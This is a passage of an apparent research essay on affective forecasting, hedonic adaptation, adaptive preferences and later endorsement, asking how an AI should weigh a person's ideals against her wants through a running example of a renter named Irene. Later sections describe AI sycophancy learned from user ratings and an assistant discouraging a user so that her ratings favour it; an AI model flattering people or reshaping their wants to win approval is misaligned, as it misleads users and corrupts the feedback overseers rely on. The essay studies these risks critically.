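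Although the study measured what happened to people rather than what they had predicted, it is evidence against the idea that anyone who expects politics to affect their life for months must have the impact bias. Earlier research is mixed. Studies in Japan, the Netherlands and the UK found no significant change in well-being after national elections, so the American result may depend on how divided the country was. Answering seven surveys in about twenty weeks may also have kept politics on people's minds.

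*Self-serving biases shape the relationship between future thinking and remembering of elections* compared how people anticipated three elections, including the one in 2024, with how they remembered them. Winners remembered the election more positively than they had anticipated it, and losers less positively, although the pattern didn't fully hold in every case. Most of that shift probably comes from learning who won, rather than from having misjudged how winning or losing would feel.

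### Why a utopia is a hard thing to forecast

This research suggests an argument against relying on professed ideals to find out what would satisfy people:

1. When Irene says communes would be best, she is partly predicting that people would be more satisfied in them.
2. People give too much weight to whatever they are attending to when they predict satisfaction.
3. Irene thinks of communes in terms of a few features, such as having no landlord and no money, and she has never lived in one.
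4. So her prediction is probably less reliable than one about a life she knows.
5. An AI that wants to know what will satisfy her should therefore give it less weight.

The formula for satisfaction shows why people may misjudge a utopia more badly than in an ordinary case of the focusing illusion. When Irene moves to a quieter flat, her job, friends and son stay much the same. She exaggerates the gain from quiet, but she is right that there is one. Moving to a commune would also change the parts of her life she isn't thinking about.

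Suppose getting rid of landlords raises her satisfaction with her housing by 4 points, and housing has a true weight of 0.1 in her overall satisfaction. If she gives housing a weight of 0.5 because she is thinking about it, she again predicts a gain of 2 points. Suppose also that her privacy, with a weight of 0.2, gets worse by 3 points, and her time with her son, with a weight of 0.3, gets worse by 1. The real change is 0.4 − 0.6 − 0.3, or −0.5, so she is also wrong about whether the change is good or bad, which people usually predict correctly. The features she neglected could just as easily have been good ones, such as having six other adults around to mind the boy. Her forecast leaves out most of what would determine her satisfaction, so it could be too low as well as too high.

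She is also predicting how other people would feel, since her communes are for everyone. Happier Lives Institute reports a 2020 study by Schroeder and Epley in which charity donors guessed what homeless people needed. On a scale from 1 to 10, donors rated physical needs such as food at 8.84 and psychological needs such as purpose at 6.81, while homeless people rated both at about 8.5. Someone who designs a society to supply what its members visibly lack could also underestimate their psychological needs, and this would affect many more people.

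However, some research suggests that people are less likely to overestimate their feelings about distant events. Moeck and colleagues describe a theory by Buechel and others that people are most likely to overestimate their reactions to events that seem important, probable and close. Irene's communes are important, but neither close nor likely. The Happier Lives Institute also describes *future anhedonia*, the belief that feelings will be weaker in the future than they are now. For example, people expect to enjoy a cash prize less if they will win it later. Irene may underestimate how much she would enjoy living in a commune in 2050. How little of commune life she pictures is therefore a better reason to discount her forecast than how far away communes are.

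The argument also applies to modest wants, because someone who wants a new flat, a promotion or a move to the coast is also predicting that it will satisfy them. Happier Lives Institute cites a study of kidney patients who expected a transplant to raise their quality of life by about 25 points out of 100 after a year. It rose by 15. They were right to want the transplant, but they overestimated how much it would help, even though they probably had more reason than most people to think about what they wanted.

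The flat has an advantage because Irene can test her forecast before she signs anything, by standing in the bedroom at eleven at night. Tested desires of any size share this advantage, though most of them are modest.

An AI could also improve Irene's forecasts before deciding how far to trust them. Levine and colleagues describe a study in which college football fans overestimated how much a win or a defeat would affect their happiness. They overestimated less when they first considered how they would spend their time in the days after the game. An AI could talk Irene through an ordinary Wednesday in a commune, from the breakfast rota to the evening meeting, and then one in the flat across town. That would bring her forecast closer to the lived-in scenarios that Yudkowsky wanted an AI to use. The AI could also show her what people who live in communes say about them, since knowing a paraplegic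 seems to help people judge a paraplegic's life.

### Has anyone tested forecasts about whole societies?

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists’ forecasts of societal change* (2024) reports that social scientists' forecasts of social trends were on average no more accurate than simple statistical models, such as assuming that the future will resemble the historical average. They were also no more accurate than the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. Social scientists did better if they had expertise in the subject and based their forecasts on earlier data. These forecasts were about what would happen to a society, but Irene's prediction about communes also requires forecasting how people would feel living in one.

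Schkade and Kahneman began with a question much closer to hers: how well can people predict the effect of a changed climate on the well-being of future generations? They suspected that people would exaggerate the effect because they underestimate how far those generations would adapt, but comparing California with the Midwest tests this only indirectly. More recently, *Psychological Forecasting in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (2026) examined whether people can predict how a major political event will affect their views of themselves and the world, though an election is still a small change compared with abolishing money.

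No study seems to have compared how satisfied people expected to be under a different economic system with how satisfied they reported being once they lived under it. The claim that people are especially bad at forecasting utopias is therefore extrapolated from studies of flats, exams, football and elections. It is plausible, but an AI can't use it to work out how much less weight to give Irene's ideal. Inverse-variance weighting depends on how widely forecasts scatter around the truth, whereas most of these studies measure the forecasts' average error. If everyone overestimated by the same amount, the AI could subtract that amount.

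These findings apply to ideals only insofar as they are predictions about what will make people feel good. If Irene thinks people would be happier without landlords, the AI has reason to doubt her. But she may also think it is wrong for one person to own another's home, whether or not ending it makes anybody happier, and surveys of Californians have no bearing on that belief. The AI could find out which she means by asking whether she would still want communes if people turned out to be no happier in them. If she says yes, these findings are no reason to give her ideal less weight.

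## Adaptation to circumstances, in feelings and in wants

Suppose Irene correctly predicts how pleased she will be during her first week in a quiet flat. By the second winter, she may have stopped noticing the quiet. Psychologists call this *hedonic adaptation*, the fading of an emotional response to a lasting change in circumstances. Wants can adapt too. If letting agents turn her down often enough, Irene may stop wanting a second bedroom. Philosophers use the term *adaptive preference* for a want that has changed to fit what a person believes she can get.

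These two processes have opposite implications for an AI. If Irene's feelings fade, getting what she wants may do her less good than she expects, but if her wants have shrunk, she may be asking for less than would do her good.

### Getting used to things

Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell proposed in 1971 that people judge each experience against what they are used to. A pay rise is pleasant until the new salary becomes normal, and then it takes another rise to bring the pleasure back. They called this the *hedonic treadmill*. It implied that no public policy could make a population happier for long. They also concluded that the happiest adults would be people with moderately unhappy childhoods, because almost everything afterwards would seem good by comparison.

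Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, describe a later version by Frederick and Loewenstein, which allows for some things that people never get used to:

ALₜ = a · Xₜ₋₁ + (1 − a) · ALₜ₋₁

uₜ = c + f(Xₜ − ALₜ)

Here X is how good the person's circumstances are at time t, and AL is the adaptation level, or what she is used to. The rate a is how quickly she gets used to things, and u is how the circumstances feel. The constant c is the pleasure or pain that something gives however familiar it is, and f is a curve that is steepest near the adaptation level.

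Suppose Irene's old flat scores 2 for quiet and her new one scores 6. Let a be 0.5 per month, and let f return the difference between X and AL. In the first month, she compares 6 with the 2 she is used to, so the improvement feels like 4. Over the next three months, her adaptation level rises to 4, 5 and 5.5, and the improvement she feels shrinks to 2, 1 and 0.5. If c is 0, the pleasure eventually disappears. If c is 1, perhaps because a full night's sleep is good however often she gets one, she keeps a pleasure of 1 for as long as she lives there.

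In this example, Irene has got used to a higher standard and would hate to move back. Frederick and Loewenstein also describe *desensitization*, in which a person reacts less to differences of any size. A desensitized Irene might hardly mind moving back. She might stop mentioning the quiet in either case, so an AI shouldn't conclude from her silence that the quiet no longer matters to her. The AI could ask how she would feel about losing it.

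### The lottery winners of 1978

The most famous evidence for the treadmill comes from a 1978 study by Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. They compared 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralyzed in accidents, and 22 people whose lives had not changed in any major way recently. The winners were not significantly happier than the comparison group. The accident victims were less happy than both other groups, but their average was above the middle of the scale, higher than the researchers expected. Many psychologists took this to mean that people adapt to almost anything.

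The study was too small to show that. With 22 people in each group, researchers have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is nearly 0.9 standard deviations, so the study could easily have missed a moderate gain among the winners. The accident victims' loss was large enough to detect. Diener, Lucas and Scollon went back to the original data in *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill* and put the gap between the victims and the comparison group at 0.75 standard deviations, which most psychologists would call large. The victims' average was above the middle of the scale, but this doesn't show that they had adapted, since most people in most countries score above the middle.

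Nobody had measured these people's happiness before the win or the accident, so the study couldn't show how much anyone had changed. Lucas, Clark and colleagues suggest in *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness* that the accident victims may have been young athletes who were unusually happy to begin with. If so, they lost even more happiness than the comparison indicates.

### Following the same people for years

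By the 1990s, many psychologists believed that each person has a happiness *set point* and returns to it after good and bad events. In 1996, David Lykken and Auke Tellegen estimated from twins that genes account for 80 percent of the stable part of well-being, and wrote that trying to be happier might be as futile as trying to be taller. But circumstances can have lasting effects even when genes have a strong influence. Researchers have to measure the same people before and after an event to find out whether its effects last.

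Every year since 1984, the German Socio-Economic Panel has asked a large sample of people in Germany how satisfied they are with their lives, on a scale from 0 to 10. Lucas and colleagues used 15 years of its data to study 1,761 people who married and stayed married. Around the time of the wedding, these people were on average 0.23 points more satisfied than before. From the second year after the wedding, their average satisfaction had returned to its earlier level.

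People varied widely around that average. Someone whose long-term change was one standard deviation above it would rise from the 45th percentile of satisfaction to the 75th, while someone one standard deviation below it would fall to the 23rd. People who reacted most strongly at first tended to keep most of their gain. The return to baseline may not be adaptation, because in a later study described by Luhmann and Intelisano, similar people who stayed single became less satisfied over the same years. Marriage may therefore have kept those who married more satisfied than they would otherwise have been.

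Other events left clearer marks. The table combines the marriage result with findings that Diener and colleagues summarise from the same kind of data.

| Event | Average change in life satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Marriage | Rose around the wedding, then returned to its earlier level |
| Death of a spouse | Fell, then took about eight years to recover almost completely |
| Unemployment | Fell, then recovered only partly |
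| Severe disability | Fell by 1.2 standard deviations among people certified as fully disabled, with very little recovery over about seven years |

*Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* (2004) found that people who lost their jobs remained less satisfied than before, even after they found new ones. Past unemployment didn't make a new spell any easier, which suggests that people don't get used to it. *The long-lasting impact of unemployment on life satisfaction* followed 355 East Germans of the same age. Those who had never been unemployed were more satisfied than those who had at all 16 measurements, including the last one in 2016, when only 2 percent of the group were out of work. This comparison is weaker, because less satisfied people may have been more likely to lose their jobs.

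However, *Do stressful life events impact long-term well-being?* compared people who lost a job between 2018 and 2019 with similar people who didn't, and found no difference in how their well-being changed. Because it measured well-being only twice, a year apart, it could have missed a sharp fall followed by a quick recovery, but it would have found a large loss that lasted the year. The German results still seem the better guide to lasting effects because they come from following many more people over many more years.

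People can also adapt well to illness. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, gave pocket computers to 49 kidney patients and 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. The patients had dialysis three times a week, for about three hours each time. For seven days, the computers prompted everyone at random moments to rate their mood from −2 to 2. The patients averaged 0.70 and the healthy people 0.83, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Only about a third of the eligible patients agreed to take part, so those who felt worst may have stayed out. Even so, most people would expect dialysis to affect someone's mood more than this.

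Most people's well-being is fairly stable, but set points aren't fixed. Over 17 years, 24 percent of the Germans in one analysis ended up significantly above or below their earlier level of satisfaction.

### Judging life and feeling good

Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-being*, retested the treadmill on lottery winners with a much stronger design. They surveyed a large sample of Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draws and compared winners of large prizes with matched players. Luck decides who wins, so the winners shouldn't differ from similar players in other ways. The researchers also committed to their methods before analysing the answers.

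Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives. The gain lasted for more than a decade and showed no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller. Much of the gain in life satisfaction seemed to come from winners being more satisfied with their finances.

*Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann et al., 2012) combines 188 publications covering 65,911 people. Buecker et al. (2023) summarise this research as showing that major events tend to affect people's judgements of their lives for longer than they affect their feelings. *Repeated Bereavement Takes Its Toll on Subjective Well-Being* describes the same pattern after the death of a spouse or child, when people's emotions recover faster than their satisfaction with life.

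Money has a similar effect in surveys of ordinary incomes. In 2010, Kahneman and Deaton found from a survey of more than 450,000 Americans that people with higher incomes judged their lives more favourably all the way up the scale, but that their day-to-day feelings stopped improving at about $75,000 a year. Later research found no such limit, while *Income and emotional well-being* (2024) puts it at around $200,000. Researchers therefore disagree about whether and where feelings level off, but agree that people's judgements of their lives keep rising with income. *Two Americas of Well-Being* (2025) found the same split in social media posts, where income was related to life satisfaction but not to expressed happiness. Posts from cities expressed more happiness and posts from rural areas more satisfaction, although what people post may not reflect how they feel.

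An AI that helps Irene choose a job would have to decide whether satisfaction or mood matters. Suppose the better-paid job would bring her satisfaction to 7.5 and her average mood to 6, while the one with shorter hours would bring them to 7 and 6.8. An AI that read this evidence correctly would recommend the first job if it measured satisfaction and the second if it measured mood.

The choice also affects how much her ideals count. When Irene judges her life as a whole, she can give herself credit for a year of tenants' meetings that she found dull at the time. If the AI counts only her mood, it treats those meetings as bad evenings. But asking people about their life as a whole may make them think of their bank balance, which they rarely think about day to day, so part of the lottery winners' gain could be a focusing illusion. It could also be real security that they seldom have reason to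 notice.

### What fading feelings count against

People living under very different conditions don't all end up equally satisfied. In surveys from around 2000, average life satisfaction on a ten-point scale was 7.85 in Canada and 4.65 in Russia, and Diener and colleagues report that a nation's wealth and human rights strongly predict its well-being. Luhmann and Intelisano add that national averages have risen and fallen in countries that went through great economic and political change, including Russia and Greece. This evidence makes it hard to believe that the treadmill works as Brickman and Campbell described. If it did, Irene's communes, the quiet flat and ending a dictatorship would all be pointless, because people would soon be no happier than before. However, comparisons between countries can't show what a particular reform would do, and none of these countries abolished money.

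The research supports some ideals more than others. A society that prevented long unemployment would spare people a loss from which they recover slowly and often incompletely, whereas constant delight would be harder to provide. If Irene likes communes because nobody there would lose their home or their work, adaptation isn't much of an argument against her.

Adaptation is a stronger reason to discount some modest wants, especially wants for things that stay the same. The *hedonic adaptation prevention model*, developed by Sonja Lyubomirsky and others, predicts that people adapt more slowly to varied pleasures that they make an effort to appreciate. One short-term study has given it some initial support. A bigger kitchen stays the same from day to day, while an hour with Irene's son might involve a football, a quarrel or a question about death. If she can have only one, the hour is probably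 the better choice.

Kahneman and Thaler predicted that a circumstance affects people's well-being for as long as it keeps drawing their attention. Silence doesn't draw much attention, so Irene's pleasure in the quiet flat will probably fade. But drilling at seven in the morning draws attention every time, and she may never have got used to it. If so, the move would do her lasting good by sparing her the drilling, even if she no longer thinks of the flat as quiet.

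The argument from adaptation is strongest against using felt happiness as the only measure of either ideals or wants. An AI that went only by mood might conclude from the dialysis patients that kidney failure does people almost no harm. It would see little reason to help them get transplants, although most of them would presumably like to travel, eat what they want and have their afternoons free. The better people adapt to a bad situation, the less such an AI would do about it. Measuring life satisfaction avoids some of this problem, but satisfaction also depends on what people have come to expect.

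### The fox and the grapes

Expectations shape wants as well as feelings. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes tells himself they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable in 1983 to describe how people stop wanting what they can't have. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster thought the process was unconscious. Wanting something out of reach is painful, and ceasing to want it relieves the pain. His account concerns only how the want changed, so it doesn't imply that the grapes would have been good for the fox.

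The economist Amartya Sen argued that deprived people often adjust their desires to what seems possible, so someone with very little may report being content. A government that measured need by how much people complained could then give the most to those who had learned to expect the most. Nussbaum (2001) took up the problem in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, part of a symposium on Sen's philosophy. She argues that justice depends on what people are able to do and be, in areas such as health and education, and that asking whether they are happy with their circumstances isn't enough.

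Gabriel applies this argument to AI. One of his three reasons not to align AI with revealed preferences is that people adapt their preferences to their circumstances. The other two are that people want things that harm them and that they have preferences about how others should behave. An AI that learned from choices made under discrimination could help continue that discrimination. If women in a town apply only for badly paid jobs because nobody has ever hired them for other work, a system that learns from their applications will keep showing them badly paid jobs.

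This argument is a reason to look beyond Irene's everyday requests. She asks for pay that lasts the month, perhaps because she gave up on anything better long ago. Her larger ideal may still include a wish for security that she no longer asks for.

But people can also adapt their ideals to what they can get. Perhaps Irene decided that money corrupts people because she realised she would never have much of it. An AI can't assume that the pressures that shrank people's wants left their ideals unchanged.

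### The risk of insulting people

Calling someone's preference adaptive can be a way of not listening to her. The philosopher Serene Khader points out that women in poor countries who accept unfair arrangements are often making sensible bargains. A woman may eat last because she depends on her husband's family and can't risk a quarrel, even though she knows it is unfair. An outsider who says she has internalised her oppression has misunderstood her, and may take away the one arrangement that protects her. Khader still thinks some preferences are adaptive in a harmful way, and she wants development workers to examine them with the people who hold them.

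Elizabeth Barnes raises a related problem in *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009). Some disabled people say they are glad to be as they are. Critics may reply that these people have merely adapted, but they would not say this about someone who is glad to be tall. The reply works only if the critics already assume that disability is bad, which is the point in dispute.

The panel studies show that people who become severely disabled are less satisfied on average, but that doesn't mean a particular person is mistaken about her own life. The drop in satisfaction might come partly from stairs, lost wages and other people's behaviour. And people disabled since birth have no earlier life without the disability to compare with.

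Begon (2015), in *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, separates two claims that these arguments tend to conflate. Claiming that a preference is a poor guide to what is best for a person suggests that something is wrong with her judgement, but claiming that it is a poor guide to what she is entitled to does not. A wheelchair user may sincerely not care whether the town hall has a ramp. The town can build one anyway without calling him irrational, because his right to enter doesn't depend on how much he wants to.

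This distinction is useful for an AI because it may have both tasks. As Irene's assistant, it can take her at her word when she says a small flat is enough. If a city used the same AI to allocate public housing, the AI shouldn't give her fewer rooms than a similar family just because she asked for less.

### Telling a modest want from a resigned one

An assistant still needs some idea of when to take a modest request at face value. Suppose Irene once wanted to buy a flat, but a bank turned her down twice. She now says she would rather rent, because owning a home is a burden. An assistant can test in several ways whether she has freely settled for less or has given up.

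Elster's account suggests looking at when and why she went off the idea of buying a flat. If it happened in the week of the second refusal, she looks like the fox, who changed his opinion of the grapes because he couldn't reach them. If it happened after she watched her sister pay for a new roof, she may have learned something. She may also have decided to stop thinking about buying because it only upset her, which is a sensible way to treat a hopeless wish. In that case, unlike the fox, she would probably still admit that owning a flat would be nice. An assistant with years of her messages could check the dates, but they wouldn't settle the question if the refusal and the roof fell in the same month, as they might.

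**What happens when the obstacle goes.** If a bank now offered Irene a mortgage she could afford, would she want to buy? Studies of lottery winners offer a similar test, on a larger scale, of whether people say they like working only because they can't afford to stop. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) reports that between 85 and 89 percent of winners in several American and Swedish studies kept working, although average prizes ranged from almost $400,000 to $7.2 million. Winners tended to use the money to work less, for example by taking a few weeks of unpaid leave or shortening their hours. So most of them wanted to work, but many had been working more than they wanted to. The result is less striking than it sounds, because the smaller prizes weren't enough to retire on.

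One such test would shift an assistant's opinion of Irene without settling it. Suppose the assistant starts with even odds that she is resigned or freely modest. It expects that once the obstacle is gone, a resigned person has a 70 percent chance of wanting more, and a freely modest person has a 15 percent chance, because a good offer can tempt anybody. If Irene decides she wants to buy, the chance that she had been resigned rises to 82 percent (0.35 / 0.425). If she still prefers to rent, it falls to 26 percent (0.15 / 0.575). The assistant would learn less from imaginary offers. People answering surveys of ideal wealth are asked to set their limits aside, but someone who gave up long ago may not take the invitation seriously.

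An assistant could ask whether Irene would be happy for her son to rent all his life. If she says she hopes he will never have to deal with a landlord, she may only be putting up with renting herself. The question is easy to ask and avoids the issue of what she deserves. But parents often want things for their children that they don't want for themselves, and her son might like taking care of a house.

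Nussbaum's test is whether what Irene has accepted leaves her below a decent minimum, so nobody has to inspect her motives. If her flat is so damp that it makes her son's asthma worse, the assistant should raise the problem, whether she is resigned to damp or has never minded it. But somebody has to set the minimum, and the people it covers may disagree with it. The test also misses resignation above the minimum. A dry rented flat would pass even if Irene had given up hope of owning one.

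**Whether it survives discussion.** Following Khader, the assistant could tell Irene what it has noticed and ask what she makes of it. She might say the refusals hurt and she would like to look at mortgages again. Or she might say she knows exactly why she stopped wanting to buy, and that she was right. Asking her is more respectful than the other tests, but it takes time, and an assistant that keeps raising the subject could wear her down.

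If the tests disagree, the assistant can still help Irene without deciding whether she is resigned. It can find her a quiet flat to rent and mention that a lender has changed its rules. Hearing about the lender takes her a minute, and it could matter a great deal if she is resigned rather than content.

### When an AI shrinks the want

An assistant can also cause resignation. Suppose Irene rates a quiet flat at 9 and her present one at 3. A month of searching has a 50 percent chance of success, so it is worth 6 on average. The assistant could instead spend the month telling her that every flat in the city is noisy, until she rates her present one at 7. Discouraging her then beats searching by 7 to 6 if the assistant uses her ratings at the end of the month, but loses by 3 to 6 if it uses her current ones.

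*Constructive Alignment* argues that people form their preferences partly by interacting with AI. Anyone who checks only whether an AI satisfied its users' expressed preferences therefore can't tell whether it respected their choices or changed what they wanted. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) shows that methods that assume fixed preferences can reward such influence without anyone intending it.

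Judging everything by Irene's present ratings would rule out the discouragement, but it would also ignore anything she learned later. If she moved to a district she now dislikes and came to love it, the assistant would still treat the move as a failure. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight definitions of what an AI should aim for when preferences can change. Each one either permits influence that people wouldn't want or makes the AI too cautious. An assistant that avoided all influence on what Irene wants, for example, couldn't tell her that the lender had changed its rules.

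## Which signal people endorse afterwards

Another way to choose between Irene's ideals and her wants is to follow one and ask her later whether she is glad. If people tend to be glad afterwards when a system serves their ideals, and regretful when it serves their wants, an AI has a reason to favour the ideals.

### Articles people want and articles they would like to want

The largest direct test, *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023), concerns news. The researchers first showed 898 people 52 social media posts about news articles. People rated, on a 100-point scale, how much they actually wanted to read each article and how much they would ideally want to. They also rated how likely they were to read it now or save it for later. The researchers then trained models to predict people's actual and ideal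 preferences for ten of the articles from their read-now and save-for-later ratings of the other 42.

In the main experiment, 6,488 new people rated the 42 articles and received one recommendation from the remaining ten. Some got the article that the actual-preference model predicted they would actually want most, some got the one that the ideal-preference model predicted they would ideally want most, and the rest got a random article. The actual-preference model was more likely to recommend a paternity scandal, and the ideal-preference model was more likely to recommend tips on personal finance. The two models often picked the same article for a person, so the main comparison covers only the 2,504 people for whom they differed.

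| Measure | Actual-preference article | Ideal-preference article |
|---|---|---|
| Chose it over a random article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (1–7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (1–7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (1–7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would pay per month for the service | $1.84 | $2.19 |
| Would use the service again (1–7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Everyone read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen it. A system that learned only from the choices, for example through the noisy-choice formula, would recommend more articles about scandals, while one that asked people whether their time was well spent would recommend more about finance.

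This is good evidence that choices and later judgements can favour different things, but weaker evidence that ideals are the better guide. People rated the article as soon as they finished it, so we don't know whether those who read about personal finance saved any money. Even those readers rated "better off" slightly below the middle of the scale. People also said what they would pay before they read anything, so their answers show only that the recommendation appealed to them.

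The experiment may also have given ideals an advantage. Khambatta and colleagues checked their models on people from the first study whose two recommendations would have differed. The ideal-preference article scored about 15 points higher than the other on how much people ideally wanted to read it, but only about 4 points lower on how much they actually wanted to. So people who got it gave up little of what they wanted. Irene gives up much more when she misses an hour with her son for a tenants' meeting.

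*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) examines why people's behaviour differs from what they say they want. Young American adults had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react to them naturally. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to high-quality sources but didn't engage with them any more than with low-quality ones. One participant had liked a single post about a conspiracy theory and then been shown many more like it.

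Kim and colleagues interviewed 20 people who had engaged with low-quality news despite giving it at most one coin. Each chose an imaginary user and built a feed for that person from 15 posts. Most participants preferred their own feed to one that ranked the posts by how much engagement they had received, and described it as more balanced and trustworthy. The results show what people think a good feed should contain, but participants never had to use the feeds they built, and they may have preferred them partly because they had made them.

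Four participants produced something close to the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose because they were thinking like a company that wants to keep its users. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but couldn't tell which sources were reliable. Following their selections would not have given these two what they ideally wanted, so a system would have needed to correct their beliefs about the sources first.

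### Approval of conversations with an AI

People also use AI for much more personal matters than news. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for exchanges that could *disempower* users, which means leading them to form less accurate beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values.

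According to Anthropic, conversations with Claude rarely had severe potential to distort users' beliefs (about 1 in 1,300), value judgements (1 in 2,100) or actions (1 in 6,000). The rates were highest in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. People usually invited this influence by asking questions such as "what should I do?" and accepting the answer, so in that sense Claude was serving their concrete wants.

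Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower users got more approval than average, whether the potential concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had actually adopted a distorted value judgement or acted against their values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, and then said things like "it wasn't me". But approval stayed above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

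Asking people afterwards whether they stand by a rating can't reveal a false belief that they still hold. Suppose Irene's landlord starts drilling the day after she complains about the noise, and she asks her assistant whether he is punishing her. The assistant says he obviously is, and she gives the answer a thumbs up. If she then sends the landlord a furious letter that the assistant drafted, she may regret it by the evening and change her rating. But if she just goes on believing that he is persecuting her, she has no reason to change it, even if he had booked the builders months earlier.

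The drop in approval is less informative than it looks. Sharma and colleagues often identified distorted actions and value judgements from expressions of regret, and people who regret following advice will tend to rate it badly. Users also chose whether to give a rating, and they rated whole conversations. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer, or how they felt a year later.

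### How a model can learn to flatter

The early approval matters because training on people's ratings can reward *sycophancy*, in which a model puts agreement or flattery ahead of the truth. Sharma and colleagues cite research from 2023 as evidence of this. In their own study, sycophantic agreement was the most common way Claude risked distorting people's beliefs.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to be helpful, honest and harmless. They wrote 360 prompts that were likely to draw disempowering replies, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and looked at which answers the reward model scored highest. Choosing those answers didn't make disempowering replies much more or less common. The model didn't reward disempowerment as strongly as the users' ratings would suggest, but it didn't remove the problem either. Sharma and colleagues warn that the AI they used to grade the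 replies was inconsistent.

A model can flatter people's grand ideals as easily as their modest wants. In some of the severe cases, Claude agreed with users who believed they were time travellers or divine incarnations. A model that has learned to please would probably tell Irene that her ideas about communes are brilliant and that her choice of flat is perfect. A high rating for either answer wouldn't show whether she values her ideas about communes or her flat more.

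One remedy is to collect ratings later. *RLHS* (2025) proposes *hindsight simulation*, in which a person or another language model sees a simulated outcome of the advice before rating it. For example, a system might recommend a flat, then simulate Irene's second month there, including the school bell, before asking for a score. The system would gain less by making the flat sound better than it is. But the simulation has to be accurate, and a rating after two simulated months may still differ from one after ten years.

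### Regret over self-discipline

How people judge a past choice can depend on how much time has passed. Kivetz and Keinan (2006) argue in *Repenting Hyperopia* that guilt about giving in to temptation fades, while regret about resisting it grows. They use *hyperopia*, literally long-sightedness, to mean too much concern with the future.

In a working-paper version, Keinan and Kivetz describe asking 63 travellers and park visitors to remember a time when they had to choose between work and pleasure, and to rate their regret from 1 to 7.

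| What they chose | Regret about a choice last week | Regret about a choice at least five years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Pleasure | 2.2 | 1.4 |

In another study, students thinking about the winter break that had just ended were more likely to wish they had worked, studied or saved more, while those thinking about the previous year's break were more likely to wish they had enjoyed themselves more. Among 24 alumni looking back 40 years, the wish to have had more fun was even stronger.

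Keinan and Kivetz suggest that giving up one pleasure seems harmless because there will be others, and that people notice only later how many they have missed. Irene can make up for going to one tenants' meeting by spending the next evening with her son, but after ten years of going every Thursday, his childhood will be over and she won't be able to make up the time.

These studies were small, and none of them followed the same people over time. Someone recalling a night out five years ago may remember the party better than the exam she failed the next morning. People who attend a university reunion may also have done well enough to feel they could have worked less. Keinan and Kivetz themselves expect compulsive shoppers and long-term smokers to regret their indulgences.

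Chun, Park and Thomas (2019), in *Cold Anticipated Regret versus Hot Experienced Regret*, found a different pattern for unhealthy habits. They argue that people make excuses for themselves immediately after eating or smoking, so they feel less regret then than they will later. At a restaurant with a dessert buffet, dieters asked before the meal rated the regret they expected to feel about eating dessert at 4.32 on a seven-point scale, while those asked after eating it rated their regret at 2.50. Part of this gap may arise because the second group excluded people who had skipped dessert, while the first included people who didn't plan to have any, perhaps because they expected to regret it.

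The two sets of findings are compatible if regret depends on whether the pleasure did lasting harm. A slice of cake eaten ten years ago has usually done none, but ten years of smoking may have. An AI can't assume that people will later think every want was foolish or every act of self-discipline wise.

The kind of ideal Irene has failed to live up to also matters. *The ideal road not taken* (2018) reports six studies in which people's most lasting regrets were more often about not becoming who they ideally wanted to be than about not being who they thought they ought to be. One reason is that people act sooner to make up for a neglected duty. If Irene attends meetings because a good neighbour should, she might soon get over missing some, but if she has always dreamed of helping to found a commune, never trying could bother her for much longer.

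Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Huh (2019) argue that choosing something enjoyable over something useful is a failure of self-control only when people break their own long-term goals and expect to regret it. Irene decided, after a year of thought, to keep her hour with her son, so keeping it isn't a failure of self-control, even if she misses a meeting.

The question itself can influence her decision. Keinan and Kivetz gave 122 students a real chance to win their choice of a drugstore voucher or a nightlife magazine subscription. Among those who first considered which choice they would regret in ten years, 68 percent chose the magazine, compared with 34 percent of those who considered which they would regret the next day and 40 percent of those who weren't asked about regret. Keinan and Kivetz's paper *Remedying Hyperopia* reports two field experiments in which thinking about long-term regret also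 led shoppers to buy more pleasurable products. An assistant that asks Irene how she will feel in ten years may therefore push her towards one answer while appearing only to help her think.

### When the system shapes the judgement

An AI has far more ways to influence Irene than the wording of one question. If it changes what she wants before it asks for her verdict, her approval may only show that the change worked.

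Suppose her assistant can arrange her Thursdays so that she spends a year going to tenants' meetings or a year staying at home. Her ratings of the two, from 0 to 10, would depend on which year she had:

| When she gives the rating | Meetings | Evenings at home |
|---|---|---|
| Before either year | 5 | 6 |
| After a year of meetings | 8 | 6 |
| After a year at home | 3 | 8 |

After a year of either going to meetings or staying at home, she prefers whichever she has been doing. She would endorse both plans afterwards, so the assistant can't use her endorsement to choose between them. If it picks the plan with the widest margin of approval, it will keep her at home, where the margin is 5 points instead of 2. That margin is wider because she would have lost more of her interest in the alternative, even though she would enjoy her evenings no more than she would have enjoyed the meetings.

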